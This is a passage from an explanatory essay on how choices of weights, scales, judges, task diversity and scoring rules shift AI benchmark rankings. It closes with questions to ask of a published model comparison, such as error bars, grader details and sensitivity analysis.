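Averaging avoids this problem by treating a point on one criterion as worth the same as a point on another. Suppose the grader had marked clarity out of five instead of ten, so that A got 2.5 and B got 4. With equal weights, A would now beat B by 17.5 points to 17, though neither briefing has changed. Choosing a scale is therefore another way of choosing weights, and it is easier to overlook. Treating points as equal is easier to defend when all the scores are in the same unit, such as dollars saved, than when a designer averages a percentage of true claims with a mark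 for style.

The theorem also no longer applies if the criteria don't disagree in every possible way. Gordienko and colleagues describe several patterns that rule out cycles when the number of criteria is odd. In one, the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, and each criterion ranks a single point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tested, and in 99% of those that used only measures of accuracy.

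If the votes form a cycle, the designer can check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the designer can publish a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. In a test on 80 other datasets, 40 gave a coherent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full list of models. A buyer could then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most to them.

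### Diverse tasks or a stable ranking

Benchmark designers usually want varied tasks, so that a high score means more than skill at one thing. Zhang and Hardt measured how much this variety destabilizes the final ranking, using seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They scored diversity from 0, if all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings are unrelated. They measured sensitivity as how far the final ranking can move after a change that leaves the order of models on each task the same.

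For benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on the task, so it works like lowering the task's weight. A program searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the ranking most. The worst combination reversed 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense and has a diversity of 0.82. Across benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96. It was 0.61 for benchmarks that combine rankings, where the change was to add weaker models.

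These worst cases allow one task to count a hundred times as much as another, which few designers would defend. But even when no task could count more than twice as much as another, 13% of the model pairs on OpenLLM could swap order, and one model could move up or down by almost half the table.

Dominance helps explain the trade-off. If every task ranks the models in the same order, the better model of any pair dominates the other, and changing the weights can't reverse them. The more the tasks disagree, the more pairs the weights can reverse. A designer could make a perfectly stable benchmark by copying one task a hundred times, but it would measure only that task. A good benchmark with varied tasks can still give an unstable ranking, because the models may be good at different things. In that case, it is a mistake to publish a single ranking.

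### Why rankings may transfer when scores do not

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2026) still considers rankings, not scores, the primary scientific product of benchmarks. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' article of the same title, which introduces the book, he bases this view on image recognition. The order of models on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark in the 2010s, carried over to many other sets of pictures. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, trained the main models on it from scratch, and got the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

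A likely reason is that harder or mislabelled pictures lower every model's score by a similar amount, as the broken tasks in Terminal-Bench seem to have done. Scores can be much further off than they were there. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions, reference answers and grading of several physics benchmarks. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists corrected or removed the faulty questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* compares the two uses of a benchmark to a compass, which only has to point the right way, and a certificate, which has to state the right level. A reliable ranking is enough for a company choosing between two agents, but a hospital deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use at all needs an accurate score.

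Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. The image models in those comparisons had learned from the same data, whereas developers train language models on different and often secret collections of text. A worse model can therefore score higher if it has seen more material like the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When every model first received the same training for each benchmark, agreement rose to about 88%.

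That is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. The remedy suits a company that plans to train a model further. It's less useful for someone who will use an agent without further training, because that person benefits from the developer's preparation. The remedy also requires at least a thousand training examples with known answers, which nobody has for merger briefings. The study used models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear how well rankings of large agents on open-ended work would transfer.

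Hardt is also sceptical that model judges can replace people in evaluating the most advanced models. Statisticians can correct a judge's bias with a small set of human verdicts, but if the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up Hardt's view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

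### The same answers with different judges

To see how much a ranking depends on the grader, one can keep the answers fixed and change only the grading. *Prosa* (2026) did this with 16 models' answers in 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three model judges first gave each answer an overall mark. Their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.986, but the two judges who differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two ranked GPT-5.2 first.

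The judges then graded the same answers with yes-or-no criteria, after the researchers had removed the trivial ones. This time all three judges ranked the 16 models in the same order. Removing the trivial criteria had lowered the share of unanimous verdicts from 87.6% to 83.8%, but it separated the models more clearly, so the remaining disagreements no longer changed the ranking.

With such a rubric, a designer can use the cheapest of the three judges. But the ranking still depends on the rubric, and the judges could agree on every rank even if the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

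Changing the judge affects a ranking more for some kinds of work than for others. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second judge regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tests, which included true-or-false questions. It agreed with the first judge on 99.6% of verdicts, and the ranking hardly changed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open requests, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges from different companies disagreed on the order of roughly 8 to 13 of 45 pairs of models, mostly in the middle of the ranking. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that a new judge often reordered the models and that the judges' rankings had little in common with those of human panels. Changing the judge therefore matters most when no external score can show which judge is right.

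Some of these reversals are noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ranked 12 models by how well their essay marks matched people's, then corrected for how strict each model was. The correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of models, but even the largest reversal was much smaller than random corrections could produce. A model that moves up one place in such a table may not have improved.

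The scoring rule can matter as much as the judge, even when the score is external. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the published runs of eight agent benchmarks. In one of them, ALE-Bench, agents write programs that earn points in a contest. The points separate the ten best agents, but all ten tie when they are scored only on whether they beat the median human. Hu recommends graded credit because a pass mark ignores everything an agent achieves beyond it. But a user who only needs a program that works may be right to use the pass mark and treat the ten agents as equal.

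### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can check choices like these only if the designers report them. The survey *Measuring what Matters* shows how often they do. Bean and colleagues selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and 29 experts in machine learning and language technology reviewed the selected papers.

About 22% of the papers did not define the quality they measured. The reviewers considered 48% of the remaining definitions contested, because people define terms such as "harmlessness" in many ways. So only about two benchmarks in five had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Nobody could write an uncontested definition of a good briefing, so a contested definition isn't a fault in itself. But when a paper gives no definition, readers have to guess what the score means.

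Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The other 84% don't show whether a model's lead is larger than chance would produce.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should:

- define the quality precisely, and measure its parts separately if it has any;
- keep other skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score;
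- choose tasks that represent the whole range of work;
- state the limitations of any data they reuse;
- check whether models have seen the tasks in training;
- use statistical methods to compare models;
- analyse the kinds of errors that models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the quality.

The survey covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, such as HealthBench and GDPval. Most papers were assessed for the survey by only one main reviewer, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the 16% figure for statistical testing is so low that it would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

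### What to ask of a published comparison

Suppose the developer of model B advertises it as the best model for merger briefings, with a score of 7.00 against model A's 6.67. A reader should first ask what "best" means. People could test and dispute a more specific claim, such as "clearest for board members who have ten minutes", and a competition lawyer would know from it to look for a different model.

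The reader also needs to know who graded the briefings, who paid the graders and how often the graders agreed. If the grader was a model, the developer should name the exact version and publish the instructions it was given. The developer should also publish the weights and the marks on each criterion. With the marks from the first table, the lawyer can double the weight of accuracy and find that A is better for legal work, which the lawyer couldn't work out from the two averages alone.

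The developer should then list every rubric, judge and set of weights it tried, along with every unreleased version of the model. Unreleased versions matter because the best of 27 variants on Arena gained points by luck. If a developer tries both equal weights and double weight for accuracy but publishes only the equal-weight result, the comparison is misleading even though the score is true.

Error bars show whether B's lead over A could be due to chance. If each average has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.42. B leads A by 0.33, less than one standard error, while A leads C by 1.33, or about three. The data support the claim that C is worse than A or B, but not that B is better than A.

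Error bars of this kind usually reflect only the choice of tasks or voters, not the variation from using a different judge or running the same judge on another day. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in 4 of 10 identical runs, and only 8 of 15 claimed orderings held in every run by every judge. The winner is often more reliable than the full ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the exam questions at random, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

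Finally, the developer should do a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the ranking with other choices that a reasonable person might make. This can be as simple as doubling each weight in turn, dropping one criterion at a time and using a second judge. It should also vary any applicable choices that mattered in earlier cases, such as Arena's weight for factual accuracy, HealthBench's penalties and GDPval's treatment of ties. In the example, if all combinations of positive weights were equally likely, B would lead in 60% of them, A in 40% and C in none.

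Sensitivity analysis doesn't settle the argument about weights, because someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable. It does narrow the disagreement, since people who would never agree on one set of weights may agree that some are absurd. It works best when graders mark each criterion separately. An Arena vote or a GDPval verdict covers the whole piece of work at once, so nobody can reweight the criteria afterwards. The evaluator can still publish separate rankings for different kinds of users and tasks, which would show a lawyer and a board member whether they should buy the same model.
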